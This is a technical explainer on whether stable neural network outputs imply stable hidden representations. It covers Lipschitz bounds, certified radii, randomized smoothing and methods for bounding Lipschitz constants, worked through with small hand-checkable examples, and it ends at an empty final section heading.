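# Robustness of internal representations versus smoothness of outputs in deep neural networks

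## Networks, hidden layers and three kinds of disturbance

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Layers of simple units connect the two lists, and each unit computes a single number from the numbers in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly each unit responds to each of its inputs, until the outputs are good enough on a large set of examples.

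Trained networks often tolerate some damage. Adding a little noise to the photograph, disabling a few units or rounding the weights slightly may barely change the scores. Researchers call a network robust when its output changes little under such disturbances, and smooth when small changes to the input produce only small changes in the output.

Whether a stable output implies stable hidden layers depends on what one disturbs, what one measures and in which units. The question matters especially to people who study the internals of networks, because hidden layers are harder to check than outputs.

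### From input to output

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write a network as a composition of functions:

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

Each f_l is one layer. The input x goes into f₁, the result goes into f₂, and so on up to f_L. A plain layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, perhaps adds a constant, then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

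The **hidden representation** of x at layer l is the vector h(x) that the layer outputs, and its entries are the activations of the layer's units. The rest of the network after layer l is the **readout**, g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Any layer can be chosen as l. The readout is a single matrix in the small networks of *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025), but in a large model it may be dozens of layers. A training objective that depends only on the output constrains h only through g.

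Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need one more term. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the **residual stream**. It starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer then adds its own result to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one layer as follows:

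h_l = h_{l−1} + (attention's contribution) + (feed-forward network's contribution)

Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately. At the end, according to the same paper, the model normalises the last vector and multiplies it by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Components communicate across layers and positions only through the stream (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so the stream is the natural choice for a transformer's hidden representation. The readout then takes the streams at several positions as input, because later attention layers draw on earlier tokens.

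Although each layer's output is added to the stream, a vector v added at layer 10 also changes what later layers add. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, points out that every layer after the tenth computes its contribution from the altered stream through non-linear functions. The shift at layer 20 is therefore v plus all the changes in the intervening layers' contributions. Those changes might magnify v or cancel it, and the architecture does not determine which.

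### Measuring a move

The Euclidean norm of a vector is its length, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²). The distance between two representations h and h′ is the norm of their difference, ‖h′ − h‖. The best-known guarantee of smoothness, the network's Lipschitz constant, also uses this norm. It is defined without reference to the hidden layers, as the smallest L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input.

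Three kinds of change can set a network moving.

A disturbance to the **input** replaces x with x + δ and leaves the network itself alone. Every layer may respond.

A disturbance to the **units** alters activations at an intermediate layer. The experimenter may add noise there or ablate a unit, which means setting its activation to zero, an average or a resampled value. Earlier layers are unaffected. The experimenter sets the change at the disturbed layer, so the question is how later layers and the output respond.

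A disturbance to the **weights** changes the function for all inputs. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) allows every weight in a layer to change by up to a fixed amount ε and bounds the effect on the classification margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) disturbs the input and one layer's weights at the same time and follows the combined error through a four-layer network.

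A change of 0.1 means something different for pixel brightness, an activation and a weight, so "robust to disturbances of size 0.1" is meaningless unless the reader knows which of the three was changed. The reader also needs to know whether the output or the representation remained stable, because evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

### A network small enough to check by hand

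Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
y = h₁ + h₂

The input (3, 1) gives the hidden representation (4, 2) and the output 6.

The first kind of disturbance is a change to the input. Raising x₂ by 1, to get (3, 2), moves the hidden representation to (5, 1), a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. The output is still 6, because the readout adds the two units and the first rose by as much as the second fell. For the same reason, x₂ can go from −3 to 3 without changing the output, while the hidden representation moves from (0, 6) to (6, 0), a distance of about 8.5, which is more than the length of either vector. Beyond 3, the second unit stays at zero and can no longer offset the increase in the first, so the input (3, 4) gives (7, 0) and an output of 7.

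If x₁ rises by 1 instead, from (3, 1) to (4, 1), the hidden representation becomes (5, 3). This is again a move of 1.41, but now the output rises from 6 to 8. The change in output therefore depends on the direction of the hidden move as well as its length.

The hidden units can also be changed directly. Ablating the second unit, which means setting it to zero, changes (4, 2) to (4, 0) and lowers the output from 6 to 4. Adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second instead changes (4, 2) to (5, 1), and the output stays at 6.

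Finally, a disturbance can change the weights. If the weight from x₂ to the first unit increases from 1 to 1.5, the representation of (3, 1) becomes (4.5, 2) and the output becomes 6.5. For the input (3, 0), the same change has no effect because x₂ is zero.

A larger change to the weights can affect the output less. Multiplying both incoming weights of the first unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 moves the hidden representation of (3, 1) from (4, 2) to (40, 2), a distance of 36, but the output is still 40/10 + 2 = 6. The output stays the same for every input because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z).

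The example is contrived, but the last trick works in any ReLU network. Braun and colleagues list it with several others that preserve a network's outputs exactly. One can reorder the units of a layer, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or insert a new unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could also rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, by rotating every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

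### Four ways to tell whether a representation changed

So far, "changed" has meant raw distance, which depends on scale. If each of 10,000 units shifts by 0.1, the representation moves by 10, but whether that is a large change depends on the vector's original length. The simplest fix is to divide the distance by the typical length of a representation at that layer.

A more practical test is to fit a **linear decoder** once, disturb the network, and check whether the same decoder still works on the new activations. A linear decoder is a weighted sum of activations that recovers some quantity of interest. In the small network, (h₁ − h₂)/2 recovers x₂ exactly as long as both units are active. Braun and colleagues ran a version of this test on linear networks whose weights drifted at random among settings that all solved the task equally well. The decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although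 the network's outputs were as accurate as before.

The remaining approach discards the individual units and records only how the inputs lie relative to one another. If the columns of a matrix H are the network's hidden representations of N inputs, the **similarity matrix** is HᵀH, an N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of representations i and j. This is very useful for comparing two separately trained networks. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) explains that a dimension of one network has no counterpart in the other, so there is no shared coordinate system in which to subtract one vector from another. Two popular scores use tables of this kind. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of two tables of pairwise distances, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of inner products after removing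 the mean and normalising.

These approaches give different results even in the two-unit network. Let a be the input (3, 1), with representation (4, 2), and let b be the input (3, −1), with representation (2, 4). Each row below describes a change that leaves the output unchanged for every input. The last column gives the entry for a and b in the similarity matrix, divided by the product of the lengths of their representations.

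| Change to the network | Distance a moves | Distance ÷ original length | Old decoder's value for x₂ at a (correct: 1) | Cosine between a and b (before: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 2.8 | 0.63 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Multiply both units by 10, divide the readout by 10 | 40.2 | 9.0 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Multiply only the first unit by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 19 | 0.99 |
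| Hold a spare unit, with outgoing weight zero, at 100 | 100.0 | 22.4 | 1 | 1.00 |

Swapping the units leaves the similarities intact but gives the decoder's answer the wrong sign. Adding the spare unit produces the largest distance in the table and makes a and b look almost identical, but the old decoder's answer is still exactly right because it gives that unit no weight. The spare unit would not affect CKA either, because its value is constant and CKA subtracts the mean.

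Which of the four is appropriate depends on the use. Someone who monitors a hidden layer through a decoder with fixed weights needs that decoder to keep working, which an unchanged similarity matrix does not guarantee. Someone asking whether two networks organise their inputs alike should ignore differences in the order of the units.

Similarity measures also disagree in this way on networks that nobody has deliberately altered. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes that CKA and a rival measure based on canonical correlations disagree about which layers of different networks are most similar, partly because each measure ignores certain transformations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained vision models. They measured how well one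 representation could reconstruct the other using only rotations and reflections, then with uniform rescaling as well, and then with any affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). In every comparison, the similarity rose as they allowed more transformations. Two layers may therefore seem very different when only rotations and reflections are allowed, but nearly identical under any affine map.

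The choice of inputs also affects how similar two representations appear. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models against the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Changing which vowels they included moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than twice the effect they were trying to measure (0.0545). A similarity matrix computed before and after a disturbance depends on its inputs in the same way, although their study did not cover disturbed networks.

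### Features and superposition

Distances and matrices treat a representation as a list of numbers, but interpretability researchers usually want to know what the numbers stand for. A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or a reference to a particular person in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction dᵢ, the hidden representation is the sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …. The inner product of the representation with a feature's direction recovers that feature's strength.

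This works perfectly when the directions are at right angles, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. In **superposition**, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Three features, A, B and C, can be represented in a plane by arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of any two arrows is −0.5. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them because they are negative. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.5, half its true value. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the representation is the zero vector, the same as if no feature were present.

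Superposition causes little interference between features when they are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, and severe interference when they are not. Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The researchers said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

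Overlap between features affects stability. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large change in the reading of one target feature, even if each contribution is negligible. A change in a representation can also be described as a change in which features are present. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary, produce such descriptions.

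### If the outputs are stable, are the hidden layers?

Klabunde and colleagues reason that when two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. They add that networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations. Almudévar and Ortega found many such cases among their vision models.

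*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes a serious argument on the other side. It proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and agree at the last layer, they also agree at all the earlier ones. This conflicts with the two-unit example less than it seems to, because "agreement" here means agreement up to an affine map, and even the paper's stricter standard permits reordering and rescaling of units. The swapped and rescaled networks therefore count as aligned with the original, although the old decoder fails on both. The network with the spare unit falls outside the theorem because a network with units that do nothing is not minimal.

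Researchers still disagree about how close trained networks come to being minimal, and about whether a hidden layer that is stable only up to a change of coordinates is stable enough for its intended use.

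## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees about the output

A function f is **Lipschitz** if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The worst pair in the whole input space sets the smallest such L, the Lipschitz constant, even if neither member of that pair resembles anything the network will meet in use. The **local Lipschitz constant** at x applies the same definition to pairs within a chosen neighbourhood of x. It never exceeds the global constant and is often much smaller.

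The two-unit network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a global constant of 2. Where both units are active, y equals 2x₁, so moving x₁ by 1 changes the output by 2, and no other region has a steeper slope. At (3, 4) only the first unit is active, so y equals x₁ + x₂, which rises fastest along the diagonal, by √2 ≈ 1.41 per unit of distance. The local constant is therefore 1.41 within a radius of about 0.7, since the second unit is inactive throughout that neighbourhood.

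For larger networks, the slopes come from the **Jacobian**, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. A tiny step v in the input moves the output by roughly the Jacobian times v, so the Jacobian's operator norm is the most the network can stretch a tiny step at that point. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use a classical theorem of Rademacher to relate the Jacobian to the Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs. The constant cannot be larger because no small step along the straight line from x to x′ is stretched by more than the supremum, so the distance between the two outputs is at most the supremum times the distance between x and x′. Restricting the supremum to a ball around x gives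 the local constant for that ball.

### Continuous, differentiable and bi-Lipschitz maps

Continuity is a weaker property that requires the change in output to approach zero as the change in input does, but not at any particular rate. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, yet a step from 0 to 0.0001 changes its output by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks.

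Neither differentiability nor a global Lipschitz bound implies the other. The function x² is differentiable everywhere, but its slope grows without limit, so it has local Lipschitz constants but no global one. The same is true of a transformer's standard attention layer. ReLU has a global Lipschitz constant of 1 but no derivative at zero.

A **bi-Lipschitz** map also has a lower bound. For some m > 0, the output always moves at least m times as far as the input, so distinct inputs have distinct outputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, illustrate the difference with matrices whose rows or columns are perpendicular and of length 1. These matrices all have a Lipschitz constant of 1. A matrix whose columns have this property preserves every distance, but if only the rows do, because there are more columns than rows, the matrix sends some directions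 to zero. A classifier with thousands of pixels as input and ten scores as output cannot be bi-Lipschitz. An ordinary Lipschitz bound only limits how far the output can move, so a network that ignored its input would have the smallest possible constant, zero.

A classifier's predicted class jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary, so it is not a continuous function of the input, let alone a Lipschitz one. When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its vector of class scores is Lipschitz, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*.

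### The product bound

Suppose that one layer f₁ has constant L₁ and the next, f₂, has constant L₂. If two inputs lie a distance d apart, their images after the first layer lie at most L₁d apart. The second layer can stretch that distance by at most L₂, so the outputs lie at most L₂L₁d apart. Repeating the step through a whole network gives

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(f_L) × … × Lip(f₂) × Lip(f₁).

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, the operator norm of W, because the added constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound for a plain ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices' operator norms. A residual layer, which adds φ(x) to x, has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + Lip(φ). The bound for a deep network can be large even when each layer's constant is modest. For example, twenty residual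 layers whose φ has Lipschitz constant 0.5 give a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

In the two-unit network, the product bound is exact. The first matrix and the readout each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, which equals the Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the first unit by 10, as in the previous section, raises the product to about 14.2 but leaves the Lipschitz constant at 2.

A pair of diagonal matrices shows the problem in its purest form. Let

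W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10).

The matrix W₁ stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and W₂ does the reverse. Each has operator norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but W₂W₁ is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Placing a ReLU between the two matrices changes neither the bound nor the Lipschitz constant.

Scaman and Virmaux show that the product bound is exact only if, at every layer, the direction that layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. They also show that activation functions such as ReLU have only a limited ability to produce this alignment. In an idealised case they analyse, each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, and these directions are random. Each activation layer then lowers the achievable stretch by a factor of about π, so the product bound for five linear layers is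 roughly 100 times too large. The directions in a trained network are not random, and the matrices rarely have one dominant direction, so a 100-fold improvement is closer to the best one can hope for than to a typical figure.

Overestimating the Lipschitz constants of activation functions makes the bound even looser. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, when the true value is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but over ten sigmoid layers it makes the bound about a million times larger.

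Overestimating L makes the guarantee weaker but still true, while underestimating it can make the guarantee false. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so practical guarantees use upper bounds.

### From a bound on scores to a certified radius

Let F be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant L. Let c be the predicted class for input x, and let m be the classification margin at x. A disturbance δ to the input changes the score vector by a vector s of length at most L‖δ‖. The score of another class j can reach that of c only if s_j − s_c is at least m.

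The difference between two entries of a vector is at most √2 times the vector's length. The extreme case is the one where the two scores move towards each other by equal amounts and nothing else moves. With a margin of 2, for example, the cheapest way to a tie is for the winner to lose 1 and the rival to gain 1, a move of length √2. So the rival can catch up only if √2 · L‖δ‖ ≥ m, and the prediction cannot change as long as

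‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

This is the **certified radius**. With a margin of 2, it is 1.41 if L = 1 and 0.059 if L = 24. The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. Luo and colleagues prove the general version, in which the factor becomes 2 if disturbances and changes in the score vector are both measured by the largest change to any single entry. A local Lipschitz constant also gives a guarantee, but only for disturbances inside the neighbourhood where the constant holds.

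A large margin by itself is no evidence of robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 makes every margin and L 100 times larger but doesn't move the decision boundaries. Brau and colleagues give an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100 or so. A network designed to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

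The derivation does not require x to be an image. Applying it to the readout g alone, with g's Lipschitz constant, gives a radius, measured in units of activation, within which no disturbance to the chosen layer's activations changes the prediction. Disturbances to the weights need a different argument because they can change L itself.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certified prediction is stable but may be wrong. If a network classifies an image of a cat as a dog and that prediction is certified, it will also classify every image within the certified radius as a dog. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a given radius.

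The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so the prediction may change just outside it or hold out to ten times that radius.

A subtler gap is that a disturbance can be small in the norm but change what the input means. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such cases in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took an image of one digit, searched for the nearest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within a fixed limit. They then asked people to label the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the automated method changed people's label in 37% of cases. Altering the images by hand raised this to 88%.

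The researchers then tried these images on a network proven robust at exactly that budget, with a certified accuracy of 87%. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated examples and on 12% of the handmade ones, which is about chance for ten digits. The proof was sound, and the network kept its prediction as guaranteed, but the correct answer had changed.

This problem is hard to fix by choosing a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance would let one classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. A smaller radius avoids false invariance near a class boundary, but the network can still be too sensitive to harmless changes elsewhere. False invariance was not yet a practical concern for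 photographs in 2020, because no method made networks robust at radii large enough to include an image of a different object.

The certificate also does not bound changes in the hidden layers. The rescaled two-unit network has the same Lipschitz constant and margins as the original, and therefore the same certificates, but the activation of one of its hidden units changes ten times as much.

Finally, the theorem applies to real numbers, but computers use rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one certification program found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) existed within that radius.

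### Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier

The product bound is often too loose to be useful for a large network that wasn't designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. **Randomized smoothing** doesn't need the network's constant. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every entry of the input.

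Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g's prediction is constant within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

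In the two-class case, the proof considers all base classifiers that vote for the top class with probability p_A at x, and finds the one whose vote share for that class drops most under a given disturbance δ. This worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share for the top class at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which falls to one half only when ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same p_A keeps at least this share. The formula is also tight, in that for any disturbance longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x for which the winning class would change.

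Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz bound. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the input. The gap between two classes' values can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by that rate gives R again.

The guarantee applies only to g. The base classifier may still change its answer after a tiny disturbance, and may even give a different answer from g at x itself. The network's own layers do not become any smoother either. The output of g is stable because g averages over noise much larger than the disturbances it protects against, so a small shift in the noise's centre barely changes the average. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1.

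Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, each certificate took 110 seconds, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only a single pass. But smoothing worked on a network too large for any other certified method of the time. The classifier used for radius 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. The one used for radius 3 had an ordinary accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 12%. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels, the full range, in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

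### Knowledge continuity measures distance in a hidden layer

All the guarantees so far need a meaningful distance between inputs, which is hard to define for text. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single distance, such as the number of characters that must change to turn one sentence into another, suits every task. For example, replacing "happy" with "sad" reverses the sentiment of a sentence but leaves its grammar unchanged. The paper proposes measuring distance in one of the network's hidden layers, and tracking the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) instead of the output.

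A network is **ε-knowledge continuous** at layer k if, for two labelled examples drawn at random from the data, the difference in their losses divided by the distance between their hidden representations at that layer is below ε on average. Examples that the network represents similarly at that layer then tend to have similar losses.

This is an average over data, so it gives a probability rather than the certainty of a Lipschitz bound. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. It implies that the chance that two random examples lie within δ of each other at layer k *and* differ in loss by more than η is at most εδ/η, which is 10% if ε = 0.1 and δ = η = 0.5. To get a bound for the neighbourhood of particular examples, we have to divide by the probability of landing there. If a fifth of all pairs are that close, the bound rises from 10% to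 50%. The simplest form of the paper's theorem keeps the bound at εδ/η even for a reference set of probability zero. This amounts to assuming that all the data lie nearby, so this form of the theorem is not a safe guarantee for a single input.

The value of ε also depends on the scale of the layer. Multiplying a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the readout by 10 makes ε ten times smaller without changing the function. Sun and colleagues discuss the extreme case, a metric that places any two distinct points a huge distance apart. This metric makes any network look perfectly continuous, and they reject it as degenerate.

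The idea has more support as a practical measure. The researchers estimated the ratio for a range of language models that classified film reviews by sentiment. The ratio, averaged over layers, explained 35% of the variation in how often an automated word-substitution attack succeeded. Penalising the ratio during training raised the accuracy of BERT, an early transformer, from 47.9% to 75.1% under that attack and slightly on unaltered reviews.

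Knowledge continuity implies a kind of Lipschitz bound, on average over the data, if the layers up to layer k are Lipschitz and any change in the output produces a proportionate change in the loss. The paper also states a converse, that a Lipschitz network with Lipschitz layers and a Lipschitz loss is knowledge continuous. But this also requires that the hidden layers not shrink distances too much, which is the lower half of a bi-Lipschitz condition and does not follow from an upper bound on stretching. Suppose that a layer shrinks one coordinate a thousandfold and the readout restores it. The network's Lipschitz constant is unchanged, but examples that differ only in that coordinate are now a thousand times closer in the hidden layer and just as far apart in loss.

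## Lipschitz bounds in trained networks and transformers

The certified radius is inversely proportional to the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a certificate for a trained network is more useful when that bound is close to the true constant. Alternatively, designers can build the network so that a small bound holds from the start.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units the network is linear, and its Jacobian is

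J = W_ℓ D_ℓ W_{ℓ−1} D_{ℓ−1} … D₁ W₀,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of J over all patterns that some input produces. With 100 hidden units there may be 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a simpler quantity K, which is the largest norm over all activation patterns, including those that no input produces. K is a valid upper bound, but calculating it exhaustively still takes time exponential in the number of units. K can also exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but K is 2 because it includes the pattern with both units on, which would give a slope of 2 but which no input produces.

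### Bounds from above and below

Cheaper upper bounds exploit the fact that successive matrices rarely stretch the same direction. One of them, due to Combettes and Pesquet, writes each D as ½(I + Z), where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. For two weight matrices this gives

‖W₂DW₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖).

For the diagonal pair from the previous section, diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10), the product bound was 100 and the true constant was 1. The new bound is ½(1 + 100) = 50.5. The number of terms in this bound doubles with each additional hidden layer.

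Pintore and Després propose bounds for two other norms, the largest change in any single entry and the sum of the absolute changes. The simpler of their bounds replaces every weight by its absolute value, multiplies the matrices together and takes the norm of the result. For the diagonal pair, this bound is exactly 1. But taking absolute values removes any cancellation between positive and negative weights. For the two-unit network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bound in the largest-entry norm is 4, twice the true constant.

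A more powerful approach is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that the input to a ReLU unit changes by u and its output by v. Then v lies between 0 and u, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. LipSDP discards everything else about the activation function. For a network with one hidden layer, it looks for the smallest ρ, together with multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, such that

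‖Δy‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for every change Δx in the input and every v. Here Δy is the change in the output, which depends linearly on v. The sum is never negative for a real ReLU network, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ √ρ · ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. Checking the inequality amounts to checking that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a **semidefinite program**, a type of convex problem that standard software solves to its global optimum.

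Using more multipliers makes the bound more accurate but requires more computation. For the diagonal pair, the bound is about 50 with one multiplier per layer and exactly 1 with one per unit, because each multiplier can then adapt to the scale of its own unit. For the same reason, the per-unit bound does not change when a unit is rescaled and its outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate, the operation that inflated the product bound earlier.

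Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a variant that couples pairs of units, but it relies on a false lemma. According to the lemma, if one unit's input rises by more than another's, its output cannot rise by less. Two ReLU units violate this when the first stays off while its input rises by 1 and the second is on while its input rises by 0.5. Only the per-layer and per-unit versions are safe to use as guarantees.

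The per-unit version took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 units in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. This brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, the per-unit bounds were tighter than those of two earlier methods. The researchers conclude that these bounds nearly equal the true constants because they are close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which the paper treats as a lower bound. That norm is not always a lower bound for a ReLU network. For example, it is 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

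The norm of the Jacobian at any input the network can receive is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the constant is the supremum of that norm. To find a tighter lower bound, one can take the largest norm over a dataset, or start from a data point and adjust the input by gradient ascent to increase the norm. If the largest norm found is 9 and LipSDP gives an upper bound of 12, the constant lies between 9 and 12. The lower bound can't be used for a certificate, because the norm may be larger at an input that wasn't examined, but it shows that a better upper bound could be at most 3 lower.

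### Building the bound into the network

It is easier to design a large network to have a given Lipschitz bound than to compute the Lipschitz constant of an existing one. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

**Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix by its operator norm. Applied to the diagonal pair, it gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), whose product shrinks every input by a factor of 100. The bound of 1 is correct, but the margins are now 100 times smaller, so the certificates are no better than with the original product bound. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration, the usual way to estimate the operator norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above.

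**Orthogonal layers** avoid the shrinkage. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so no direction is lost and the product bound for a stack of such matrices is exact. There are three main ways to train them:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls each matrix W towards orthogonality during training, but usually leaves it slightly off, so the bound is only approximate.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal.
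- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by another orthogonal matrix at each step.

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards every change in a unit that is off, so designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often prefer activation functions that preserve the length of small steps. GroupSort, for instance, only rearranges entries by sorting them within small groups. Brau and colleagues describe a theorem that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. A later result shows the same for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections. The question is open for functions with several outputs, including every classifier that outputs a vector of scores.

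If every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz, a change to the input moves each hidden representation by no more than the size of that change. Bounding only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network does not guarantee this.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have useless certificates if its margins are tiny. Its training loss therefore usually rewards a margin of at least √2 · ε, where ε is the radius to certify.

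### Certified accuracy in 2026

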